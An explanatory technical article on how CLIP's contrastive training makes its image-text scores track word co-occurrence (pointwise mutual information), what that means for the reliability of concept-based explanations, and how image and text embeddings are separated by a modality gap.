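# Why CLIP's text concepts correlate with images, and how far explanations built on them can be trusted

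## What is CLIP, and what is a concept-based explanation?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the networks so that the lists for a picture and its caption are close together. The closeness of two lists gives a score for how well any phrase fits any picture. People use this score to search photo collections, sort pictures into categories and filter training data for other models. Researchers in explainable AI, which studies why neural networks produce the outputs they do, use it to describe in words what a network has extracted from an image. A concept-based explanation of a classifier's output "zebra" might consist of the words "stripes", "mane" and "savanna". How far we can trust such an explanation depends on what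 the score measures, and therefore on how CLIP produces it.

### Two encoders and one score

In most versions of CLIP, the image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into small square patches, mixes information between them over many layers, and condenses the result into a single vector. The text encoder is also a transformer, and it condenses a phrase into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in several of OpenAI's versions). The vector for an image or a text is called its embedding, and the space both encoders map into is called the shared space.

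CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $t$, the score is then the scalar product

$$s = v \cdot t,$$

which for vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this cosine the CLIP score and, like many others, report it multiplied by 100, so that 0.18 becomes 18.

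CLIP encodes a picture as a single embedding before comparing it with any phrase. It uses that same embedding for "dog", "lawn" and "chimney", and doesn't go back to search the pixels for a chimney.

### The training objective

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets was paired with a given image. Nobody marked what the images contained, so the pairings were the only labels.

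Take a batch of $N$ pairs and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$. The training adjusts both encoders to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\gamma s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to caption $i$, among all the captions in the batch, given image $i$. The second is the probability that it assigns to image $i$, among all the images, given caption $i$. The loss is called "symmetric" because it uses both. It reaches zero only if both probabilities are 1 for every pair in the batch.

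The factor $\gamma$ sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in cosine. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) writes the same loss with a temperature $T = 1/\gamma$, so a lower temperature means a sharper choice. CLIP learns $\gamma$ along with its other parameters. OpenAI capped it at 100, and the released models have values close to that. At $\gamma = 100$, a lead of 0.03 in cosine gives odds of $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1.

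A batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. The cosines here are invented, though of a realistic size:

| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a horse in a field" | "a laptop on a desk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | **0.30** | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| photo of the horse | 0.26 | **0.28** | 0.14 |
| photo of the laptop | 0.16 | 0.15 | **0.29** |

With $\gamma = 100$, the dog photo's row becomes the exponentials of 30, 27 and 15. The dog caption gets 95.3% of the weight, the horse caption 4.7%, and the laptop caption about three parts in ten million, so the dog photo's loss term is $-\log 0.953 \approx 0.049$. In the other two rows, the matching caption gets 88.1% for the horse photo (a loss term of 0.127) and nearly 100% for the laptop photo (0.000). Down the columns, the matching photo gets 98.2% for the dog caption (0.018), 73.1% for the horse caption (0.313), and nearly 100% for the laptop caption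 (0.000). The average of the six terms is 0.084. With $\gamma = 10$ and the same cosines, the dog photo's weight would be 51% on the dog caption and 11% on the laptop caption.

Two properties of the loss affect everything built on the score. First, training pushes an image away from each wrong caption in proportion to the probability that caption receives, so in this batch nearly all of the correction goes into telling the dog from the horse, and the laptop has almost no effect. Second, the loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.2 to all nine would leave every probability unchanged. Training therefore never fixes a level above which a phrase counts as true of a picture. In practice, good matches score far below 1, partly because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. LAION-400M, a public collection built to resemble CLIP's training data,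 keeps only pairs with a CLIP cosine of at least 0.3.

The formula also has no term for whether a caption's words name visible things. Any regularity that helps match pictures with their texts lowers the loss, including which things usually occur together.

### Classifying without examples

A trained CLIP can sort pictures into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes each category as a made-up caption, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and computes the embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$. The prediction is the category whose caption has the highest cosine with the image:

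$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k}\; v \cdot t_k$$

In this way CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures used to train ResNet-50. OpenAI also reported limitations, including that CLIP was only slightly better than chance at counting objects and that its results could shift with the wording of the prompt.

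They also shift with the list of candidates. In one of OpenAI's own tests, researchers gave the model a set of race labels along with some offensive terms, including "criminal" and "animal", and it put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under in the offensive category. After the researchers added the label "child", the figure dropped to about 8.7%, although the pictures and their embeddings were the same. The model had chosen an offensive label because it had the highest cosine similarity among the available labels, which doesn't show that the label fitted the picture.

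### The encoders in use in 2026

OpenAI's models now have many successors built on the same plan. SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, presented for Google DeepMind, is among the most common, and its loss differs from CLIP's. Instead of having captions compete for an image, it treats every combination of an image and a text in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) gives the term for one combination as

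$$-\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, v_i\cdot t_j + b)\big),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ and $b$ are scaling constants. A batch of about 32,000 pairs thus holds roughly a billion questions, of which one in 32,000 has the answer yes. Yes still means "this text came with this image", so the change of formula leaves the source of the labels as it was. SigLIP 2 adds further training tasks, such as writing captions and locating the regions that they describe. In the table that Tschannen and colleagues give, a SigLIP 2 model of the "L" size reaches 82.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's model of that size.

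Meta's Perception Encoder, described in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), relies on CLIP-style contrastive training for its main stage. The most recent broad comparison is in *Clipstral* (2026), the technical report on an encoder that Mistral released in November 2026 and trained with CLIP's symmetric loss. It covers SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder, MetaCLIP 2 from Meta, TIPSv2 from Google, C-RADIOv4 from NVIDIA, and two embedding models adapted from language models, Qwen3-VL-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2. The largest Perception Encoder leads on ImageNet with 85.2%. SigLIP 2 remains strong as a component of larger systems, and its variants take the first nine places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

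High accuracy on whole pictures does not carry over to details. *Clipstral* includes a test in which all candidate captions describe the same large photograph but differ in one small feature. For example, one caption might describe the statues on a bridge as golden and another as white. On the full images, every encoder scored within 10 points of chance, while people chose correctly 98.6% of the time.

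Researchers working on explanations have been slow to adopt the newer encoders. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, ran most of their experiments on one of OpenAI's 2021 models because earlier studies had done so. It isn't clear that a newer encoder would have given them better results. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested its explanation method with four encoders and got its best results with SigLIP on photographs of faces and with CLIP on everyday scenes.

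### Explaining a classifier in words

A concept-based explanation explains an image classifier's output by assigning weights to concepts, which are words or short phrases such as "striped" or "wing". Heat maps, a common alternative, mark the pixels that most influenced the output, but a bright patch on a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the stripes, the colour or the outline of the body mattered.

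Been Kim and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2018, the concept activation vector. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how to construct one. To build a vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, runs them through the classifier, and records the numbers that one of its layers produces. The researcher then fits a flat boundary, a hyperplane, between the two groups in the space of those numbers. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. To test whether the classifier uses the concept, Kim and colleagues measured how the output for "zebra" changes when the layer's numbers move a short way along the vector. The method depends on which pictures are chosen. If all the striped examples come from the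 savanna, the boundary may separate savanna from everything else.

A concept bottleneck builds the concepts into the classifier from the start. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it by two stages: a concept encoder turns the image into a list of scores, one for each concept, and a classifier predicts the class from those scores alone. If the second stage is linear, the output for class $y$ is a sum

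$$\sum_{k} W_{yk}\, c_k(x),$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the score of image $x$ on concept $k$ and $W_{yk}$ the weight of that concept for the class. Each summand is one line of the explanation: so much for "has wings", so much for "is red". A user who sees that the bottleneck has wrongly scored "is red" can correct the entry and watch the prediction change.

The first bottlenecks learned their concept scores from human labels, which were expensive to collect, and this limited the method. According to OpenAI, labelling ImageNet took over 25,000 workers, who only had to name the object in each picture. Ozdemir and colleagues use a list of 4,751 concepts for ImageNet. Answering yes or no for each concept on all 1.28 million training pictures would take about six billion judgements.

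CLIP seemed to make this labour unnecessary. Kazmierczak and colleagues write that researchers adopted it as "a free source of concepts". A language model supplies the phrases; one group asked GPT-3 to describe what each class looks like. CLIP's text encoder turns the phrases into embeddings, which form a fixed concept dictionary. The cosine similarity between an image and each entry replaces the human label, and researchers train only the final classifier. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) makes the entries a little more stable by averaging the embeddings of several captions that mention the same concept. It also fits linear maps between CLIP's space and the embeddings of other vision models, so that CLIP's vocabulary can describe networks trained without text.

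A concept list can be almost any size. The list that Ozdemir and colleagues use for a dataset of bird species began with 370 concepts. Most bottlenecks use no more than a few thousand, because each concept adds weights to learn, but *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns no such weights and draws on millions of concepts.

When CLIP replaces human labels, no person checks whether the concept is in the picture. A human label of "chimney" means that somebody saw a chimney. Cosine similarity only measures how closely the picture's embedding and the word's embedding align, and it can be high because the word is associated with what the picture shows. Schmalwasser and colleagues used CLIP to choose names from 20,000 English words for ten concept activation vectors, each representing a known class. The names for cat, dog and ship were apt, but the best match for frog was "mating", and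 "frog" came fifth.

Explanations of single images can be more plainly wrong. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) tests a photograph of a person holding a laptop with SpLiCE, a method that rebuilds an image's embedding from a few dictionary entries. SpLiCE's words for the photograph included "protester", "chimney" and "hvac" (heating, ventilation and air conditioning). The paper uses this example to promote a competing method, which produced "laptop", "table" and "people", so the example doesn't show how often such errors occur. Kazmierczak and colleagues call such an error concept hallucination when the surroundings suggest a concept that the image does not contain.

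The list is wrong as a description of the photograph, but SpLiCE was describing a vector. If training had placed pictures like this one near the word "protester", the word would be accurate about the network even though the photograph shows no protester. An explanation that names something nobody can find in the picture may therefore have failed, or it may have shown what the network's output depends on.

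## Why does CLIP's training bring related images and phrases together?

If CLIP's training fully minimized its loss, the score for an image and a text would measure how much more often the text appears with that image than with images in general. Whether something is visible in an image affects this score only by influencing what people write next to pictures.

### The score at which the loss is lowest

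Let $x$ be an image, $t$ a text and $s(x,t)$ the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Let $p(t)$ be the share of training pairs that have the text $t$, and $p(t \mid x)$ the share among pairs whose image is $x$. Most photographs appear only once in the training data, so it helps to think of $x$ as a kind of image.

In a batch of $N$ pairs, one text belongs to $x$. The other $N-1$ belong to other images, which makes them random draws from $p(t)$. Suppose somebody knew all these frequencies and had to guess which text belongs to $x$. If the answer is text $i$, the chance of getting exactly this set of texts is $p(t_i \mid x)$ times the product of $p(t_l)$ over all the others. Every position is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

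$$P(i) = \frac{p(t_i \mid x)\prod_{l \neq i} p(t_l)}{\sum_{j} p(t_j \mid x)\prod_{l \neq j} p(t_l)} = \frac{r(x,t_i)}{\sum_j r(x,t_j)}, \qquad r(x,t) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all $N$ values $p(t_l)$ gives the second form. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) gave this derivation in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for a loss they named InfoNCE. CLIP's loss is the two-directional version of InfoNCE.

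CLIP's own guess has the same form, with $e^{\gamma s(x,t)}$ in place of $r(x,t)$. The loss averages minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right text, and this average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The exponentials must then be proportional to the ratios:

$$\gamma\, s(x,t) = \log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + a(x).$$

The offset $a(x)$ can differ between images, because a factor shared by all the texts cancels out of the fraction. The other half of CLIP's loss, which picks the image for a given text, leads to the same logarithm, since $p(x \mid t)/p(x)$ and $p(t \mid x)/p(t)$ both equal $p(x,t)/(p(x)\,p(t))$. Here the offset $b(t)$ depends only on the text. To minimise both halves, a score needs $a(x) = b(t)$ for every image and every text, and only a single constant $C$ can satisfy that:

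$$\gamma\, s(x,t) = \log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + C.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the text. The PMI is positive if the text is more common with this image than with images in general, negative if the text is less common, and 0 if it is equally common. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's symmetric loss.

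*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that InfoNCE learns the ratio only up to a constant factor, so $C$ can take any value. A single CLIP score therefore can't show whether a text appears with an image more often than chance, but the difference between two scores can show which text is favoured and by how much. At $\gamma = 100$, one point of CLIP score (after multiplying by 100) equals one unit of PMI in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 2.7 in relative frequency.

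SigLIP's yes-or-no loss also trains the model towards PMI. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a loss of this kind is minimized when the model's score equals PMI plus a constant, which is the logarithm of the ratio of true pairs to false ones. In SigLIP's batches, where about one pair in 32,000 is true, the constant is about −10.4. An ideal SigLIP would thus give "yes" a probability above 50% only if the text were some 32,000 times as common with the image as in general. Switching from CLIP to SigLIP supplies the zero point that CLIP lacks, but the model still learns a frequency ratio.

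### What keeps a real model from reaching it

The derivation assumes that the encoders can produce any pattern of scores and are trained enough to find the best one. Uesaka and colleagues also let the batch grow without limit, although van den Oord and colleagues show that the best score is the same for any number of wrong texts. Batch size still matters in practice. The image encoder can learn from the caption "a boat in the harbour" to separate harbours with boats from harbours without them only if the batch contains both, and a small batch seldom does.

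CLIP's encoders can't reproduce every possible table of PMI values, because they represent each image and each text with only a few hundred numbers. The PMI values of $n$ images and $n$ texts form an $n \times n$ table. Uesaka and colleagues show that scalar products of $d$-dimensional vectors, plus a constant, can only produce tables of rank $d+1$ or less. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, from which all the other rows can be built as weighted sums. For $d = 512$ the limit is 513, while the training data has 400 million pairs. If the true table has a higher rank, CLIP can't match all of its entries. CLIP's vectors must also have unit length, which restricts them further. The squares of an image vector's cosines with mutually perpendicular text vectors add up to at most 1, so it can have a cosine of 0.3 with at most 11 of them.

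It is harder to say how much worse the rank limit makes the model. Uesaka and colleagues trained a model without this limit, in which each input gets a set of weighted vectors, on 12 million image–text pairs. Linear classifiers on its embeddings averaged 79.1% accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same pairs. The gain is small, but classification accuracy only indirectly measures how closely the scores follow PMI.

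If a text never accompanies a kind of image, their PMI is minus infinity, which no cosine can reach. The model can only give the pair a low score, and how low depends on what else it has learned about similar images and texts.

The last difficulty is that most concept dictionaries contain single words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the text paired with an image was usually a full sentence and rarely a single word. There is little data on how often "boat" is the whole caption of a picture. The embedding of "boat" depends on how the text encoder generalises from sentences that contain the word, and those sentences also mention harbours, lakes and fishermen. Radford and colleagues reduced the mismatch with training captions by putting each ImageNet class name into "A photo of a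 …", which raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5 points.

### A harbour without a boat

An invented collection of 10,000 captioned photographs shows what the formula implies for something absent from an image. For simplicity, the "text" here is the fact that a caption contains the word "boat", which is true of 4% of all the captions. Of the 500 harbour photographs in the collection, 400 show a boat, and 192 of those have captions containing the word. The other 100 show no boat, but 8 of their captions still contain the word, perhaps because the photographer was on a boat.

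For a harbour photo with a boat, 192 of 400 captions, or 48%, contain "boat". That is 12 times the overall share of 4%, so the ideal score is $\ln 12 = 2.48$, leaving out the constant. For a harbour photo without a boat, the share is 8%, twice the overall share, so the ideal score is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The other 200 captions that contain "boat" belong to the 9,500 remaining photos, where the share is about 0.53 times the overall share and the ideal score is $\ln 0.53 = -0.64$.

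So even a perfect model would give an empty harbour a higher score for "boat" than the average photograph from elsewhere. It would also clearly separate the two kinds of harbour, which differ by a factor of six in frequency, or 1.8 points on the scale of CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

Now suppose the image encoder recognises harbours but can't separate those with boats from those without. Both kinds then get the same embedding, so the best available score depends on their combined captions: 200 of 500, or 40%, which is ten times the overall share. Both score $\ln 10 = 2.30$. The score for the empty harbour rises by 1.61, while the score for the harbour with a boat falls by only 0.18.

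Captions that mention unseen things are one cause of the high score, and the encoder's failure to separate the two harbours is another. Removing the 8 misleading captions from the example shows how much each contributes:

| Ideal score for "boat" | Harbour with a boat | Harbour without a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder separates the two kinds | 2.48 | 0.69 |
| Encoder gives both the same embedding | 2.30 | 2.30 |
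| No caption names an unseen boat; encoder separates the two kinds | 2.51 | −∞ |
| No caption names an unseen boat; same embedding for both | 2.28 | 2.28 |

PMI on its own does not make an absent concept score highly. If the captions were accurate and the encoder distinguished empty harbours from other harbours, the model would give the empty harbour the lowest score it could. But if the encoder generalises from the setting, correcting the captions only lowers the score from 2.30 to 2.28.

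Learning to recognise the setting lowers the encoder's loss more than learning the detail. If all that mattered about a caption was whether it mentioned a boat, recognising harbours would lower the average loss in this example by 0.037. Separating harbours with boats from those without would lower it by another 0.003, about a twelfth as much. Real training data also includes boats on lakes, on trailers and in museums, where recognising the boat itself is useful. We would therefore expect CLIP to respond to both the object and its surroundings, but the theory does not determine how much it responds to each.

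Even with a perfect encoder, explanations based on PMI also favour rare, specific words over common ones, because PMI divides by $p(t)$. Suppose that 20 captions in the collection contain "marina", all of them with harbour photos and spread evenly over those with and without boats. A harbour photo then has a 4% chance of a caption that says "marina", against 0.2% overall, so the score is $\ln 20 = 3.00$. "Boat" scores only 2.48 in a photo where a boat is in plain view and the caption is 12 times as likely to say "boat" as captions overall. To pick the most probable word, a classifier would have to add $\log p(t)$ back, as Uesaka and colleagues do in their theoretical analysis. The zero-shot classifier that Radford and colleagues describe has no such term.

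### How the setting gets into the score

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, describe the same mechanism in terms of vectors. They write an image embedding as a sum of four parts: one for the object, one for the context, one for the interaction of the two, and a remainder. The CLIP score is a scalar product, so it splits in the same way:

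$$s = v_{\text{object}}\cdot t + v_{\text{context}}\cdot t + v_{\text{interaction}}\cdot t + v_{\text{rest}}\cdot t,$$

where $t$ is now the embedding of a text such as "boat". A photograph of an empty harbour has no boat to contribute to the first term, but the second can still raise the score. From the gradient of the loss, Peng and colleagues derive that frequent joint occurrence of an object and a context increases the similarity between the context part of the image and the text for the object. Training also strengthens the interaction part for familiar combinations. An object in an unfamiliar place gets little help from the interaction part, while the place itself raises the scores of the objects that usually appear there. If the second effect is large enough, CLIP picks the wrong class.

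The decomposition needs some care because Peng and colleagues define the context part as the average embedding of all images with that context. Most harbour photographs have boats in them, so their average would point towards "boat" even if the encoder separated objects from contexts perfectly. Peng and colleagues also report that the context part of the score remains nonzero for images that show only background, but this means little because CLIP's scores include a free constant. Better evidence that context affects the score would be a higher "boat" score for an empty harbour than for an empty street.

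*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) groups CLIP's predictions by image background and lists the classes CLIP chose most often for each. Railway tracks led to "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains. The paper attributes this to the training data, where tracks and trains presumably appear together, but it infers the link from the predictions and does not count the captions.

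### Counting word pairs in the training captions

Testing the link directly requires CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released. Radford and colleagues do report that they searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The cap evens out how often individual words appear, but it doesn't control what they appear with.

Qu and Xie turned to LAION-400M, for which both the captions and CLIP models trained on them are public. They reduced every word to its dictionary form, removed function words such as "the", and kept the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. For each pair of words they computed the PMI within captions:

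$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

This is the PMI of two words, whereas the formula for the ideal score uses the PMI of an image and a text. The two are related, because a word that often shares a caption with "broom" will often accompany pictures that contain brooms. Dividing by $p(a)\,p(b)$ is important for the experiment because rare pairs usually consist of rare words, and earlier work had found that CLIP is worse at recognising things that are rare in its training data. The division removes most of the effect of the individual words' rarity, so one can compare the same common object in usual and unusual pairings.

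For their main test, Qu and Xie paired words for ImageNet classes with other words that a picture can show. They chose 200,000 pairs across the full range of PMI, including pairs that never share a caption in LAION-400M. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator, Flux.1-dev, turned it into a picture. They then measured how accurately a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the ImageNet class in each picture of the resulting dataset, GenPairs. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of 30%. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was $r = 0.97$. When they averaged PMI over all the word pairs in the caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the accuracy gap was 18 points.

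The correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over many images, since CLIP is either right or wrong on a single image. It means that accuracy rises very regularly with PMI, not that PMI nearly determines whether CLIP gets a particular image right. The 14 points are the better guide to the size of the effect.

Image generators also learn from captioned web images, so Flux.1-dev might draw unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie judged its pictures realistic even at low PMI, but they list this possibility as a limitation. Their second dataset, ImageNet-Paste, reduces the problem by starting from real photographs. They generated pictures of other objects, scaled each to at most 10% of the photograph's size, and pasted it at a random place. The original object remained in the photograph, usually in full view. Accuracy still differed by 10 points between the pasted objects with the highest and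 lowest PMI, and PMI and accuracy were correlated at $r = 0.75$.

Larger models did little better. Across four sizes of CLIP, all trained on LAION-400M, the gap on GenPairs shrank from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects, it learned to cope with pasted objects but not with unusual combinations in a coherent scene. The gap on new photographs with pasted objects fell from 10 points to 1, but on GenPairs the model depended on PMI about as much as one that they had fine-tuned on unedited photographs.

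The effect also appears in systems that contain CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 is a language model that answers questions about images, which it receives through a CLIP encoder. Qu and Xie trained a version with an encoder trained on LAION-400M and computed the average PMI of the words in each question and its answer. The accuracy gap between high- and low-PMI questions was 15 points on both TextVQA, which involves reading text in images, and the open-ended questions of VQAv2, a general test. For yes-or-no questions it was 4 points. The public version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's encoder, had gaps of 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on the open-ended questions. The PMI values still came from LAION-400M, so large collections of web captions apparently contain much the same word pairs.

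Qu and Xie found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI ($r = 0.77$), and they conclude that it tends to do so whatever the image contains. But they measured this only on questions whose correct answer was "yes", where a higher rate of "yes" is the same as higher accuracy. Telling bias from better recognition would require the rate of false "yes" answers on questions whose correct answer is "no".

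Qu and Xie's whole study has the same gap when used as evidence about explanations. They measured how often CLIP finds an object that is present, but not how high an absent concept scores. An error at low PMI can occur because the right class scored too low or because a wrong one scored too high, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Their results do show that CLIP's output depends on which words share captions in the training data.

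### Can CLIP recognise combinations it has never met?

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* that CLIP mostly succeeds on new combinations of objects, which suggests that its scores don't depend only on which objects appeared together in training. They picked examples from two standard collections of captioned photographs. Each object in an example had appeared in a given model's training data, but the objects had never all appeared together. They counted an object as present in a training pair only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture.

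CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its top ten results. It did about as well on new combinations of objects as on known ones when given a caption, and slightly worse on the new ones when given a photograph. For both new and known combinations, the geometric mean of how often each object had appeared in the training data predicted success well. A single rare object is enough to lower that prediction. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to understand each object class independently.

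This seems to contradict Qu and Xie, but the two tests differ in several ways. Wiedemer and colleagues count a combination of three objects as new even if every pair within it is common. Their photographs show ordinary scenes, while GenPairs includes combinations that hardly anybody would photograph. Their test is also more forgiving, because a caption offers several words to match and CLIP gets ten attempts instead of one. Both results can hold if CLIP's score for an object depends on the object itself and also rises when the things that usually appear with it are present. The harbour example suggests this mixture, which rules out the extreme case in which the score for "boat" only detects harbours.

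Their data also show how incomplete captions are. Between 17% and 44% of the test examples, depending on the training set, were new combinations when judged by the objects in the captions. The figure rose to between 89% and 98% when judged by the objects in the photographs, because captions mention background objects only some of the time.

### Usual and unusual company in real photographs

The most recent measurements use neither generated images nor captions. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked every instance of 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they ranked the others by normalised PMI, which is PMI divided by $-\log p(a,b)$ so that it runs from −1 to 1. A toaster is a typical partner for a microwave and an atypical one for a car, and no photograph in COCO's training set contains both a toaster and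 a giraffe. They then compared photographs of an object with partners from the top fifth of its ranking to photographs of it with partners from the bottom fifth.

CLIP's average precision, which measures how well its scores rank pictures with the object above pictures without it, was 9.5 points lower when the object appeared with things it rarely appears with. For OpenCLIP, an open reproduction with the same architecture and two billion training pairs, the difference was 11.0 points. Five times as much data was therefore not enough to reduce the problem, though the comparison doesn't show that extra data makes it worse, because the two training sets differ in more than size. Gairola and colleagues counted how often objects appear together in COCO. These patterns may differ in CLIP's own training data, and a mismatch would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

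Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 scenes in which an object appears alone or with up to five others. For both CLIP and OpenCLIP, the difference between typical and atypical scenes grew with the number of other objects. To check whether poor image quality was the cause, they asked people to list what they saw in an early version of the scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it was alone and in 97.3% of those where it appeared with things that never accompany it in COCO. A classifier built on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, dropped from 98.0% to 67.0%. Since the unusual scenes were clear enough for people, poor images are less likely to explain Qu and Xie's results, although those came from a different generator.

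DINOv3 learned from images alone. On the real photographs, it also did worse when objects appeared in atypical combinations, by 8.6 points on a different measure of accuracy. Certain objects tend to appear together in the world as well as in text, and a network can learn this from images alone. However, the classifier that turned DINOv3's embeddings into object names learned from COCO's labels, so part of the dependence on typical combinations may have come from those labels.

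## How are image and text vectors arranged in the shared space?

CLIP maps images and texts into one space, but the image embeddings lie in one narrow region and the text embeddings in another, so a photograph is usually closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. This matters for explanations because a word's score depends partly on where its embedding lies relative to images in general, regardless of which picture we are explaining.

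### The modality gap

The distance between two embeddings of length 1 is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A matching photograph and caption often have a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.3, they are 1.18 apart, at an angle of 73°. Two images or two captions are more alike on average. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP's transformers and found an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. Two photographs with a cosine of 0.47 are 1.03 apart. Researchers call the region occupied by each kind of embedding a cone, because its vectors all point roughly the same way from the origin.

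Liang and colleagues named the separation of the two cones the modality gap ("modality" means the kind of input, here image or text). The simplest measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\|g\| = \|\mu_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{txt}}\|.$$

For CLIP they found a distance of 0.82, on a scale where the maximum is 2.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, put photographs and captions into one search index, then searched it for the caption of a given photograph or the photograph for a given caption. The ranking quality was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, because items of the same kind as the query ranked first.

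CLIP's usual tasks avoid this competition. In zero-shot classification, every candidate is a text, and only the order of the candidates matters. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about search, where the right caption only needs a higher cosine than the other captions, whether that cosine is 0.3 or 0.9. In its experiments, narrowing the gap with additional loss terms hardly changed search results but improved the grouping of images and texts by topic, which depends on the distances themselves.

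Most of the gap between image and text vectors lies along very few directions. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) compared each coordinate's average over images with its average over texts. The two averages were nearly equal for most coordinates but very different for a few, and two of those few were enough to tell every image from every text. Sharma and Saxena tested 23 pairings of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder with a dataset. In every pairing, a single direction accounted for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the image and text averages.

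### Why the two regions stay apart

Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text embeddings to the encoders' random initialisation. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. For a random ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the inputs were pure noise. Each of 25 random initialisations gave a different cone, so two separate encoders start with their embeddings apart. They then shifted a trained CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, this increased the loss, which suggests that minimising the loss does not favour closing the gap.

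The form of the loss explains part of this. Suppose every image has the coordinate 0.4 along some direction and every text has −0.4. That direction then contributes −0.16 to every cosine, and adding the same constant to every score does not change CLIP's loss. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) proves that when training starts from two tight, distant clusters, it first shrinks each cluster's spread along the line between them. Once that spread is gone, and if the matching probabilities are balanced across the batch, training aligns images and texts in all other directions and leaves this one unchanged.

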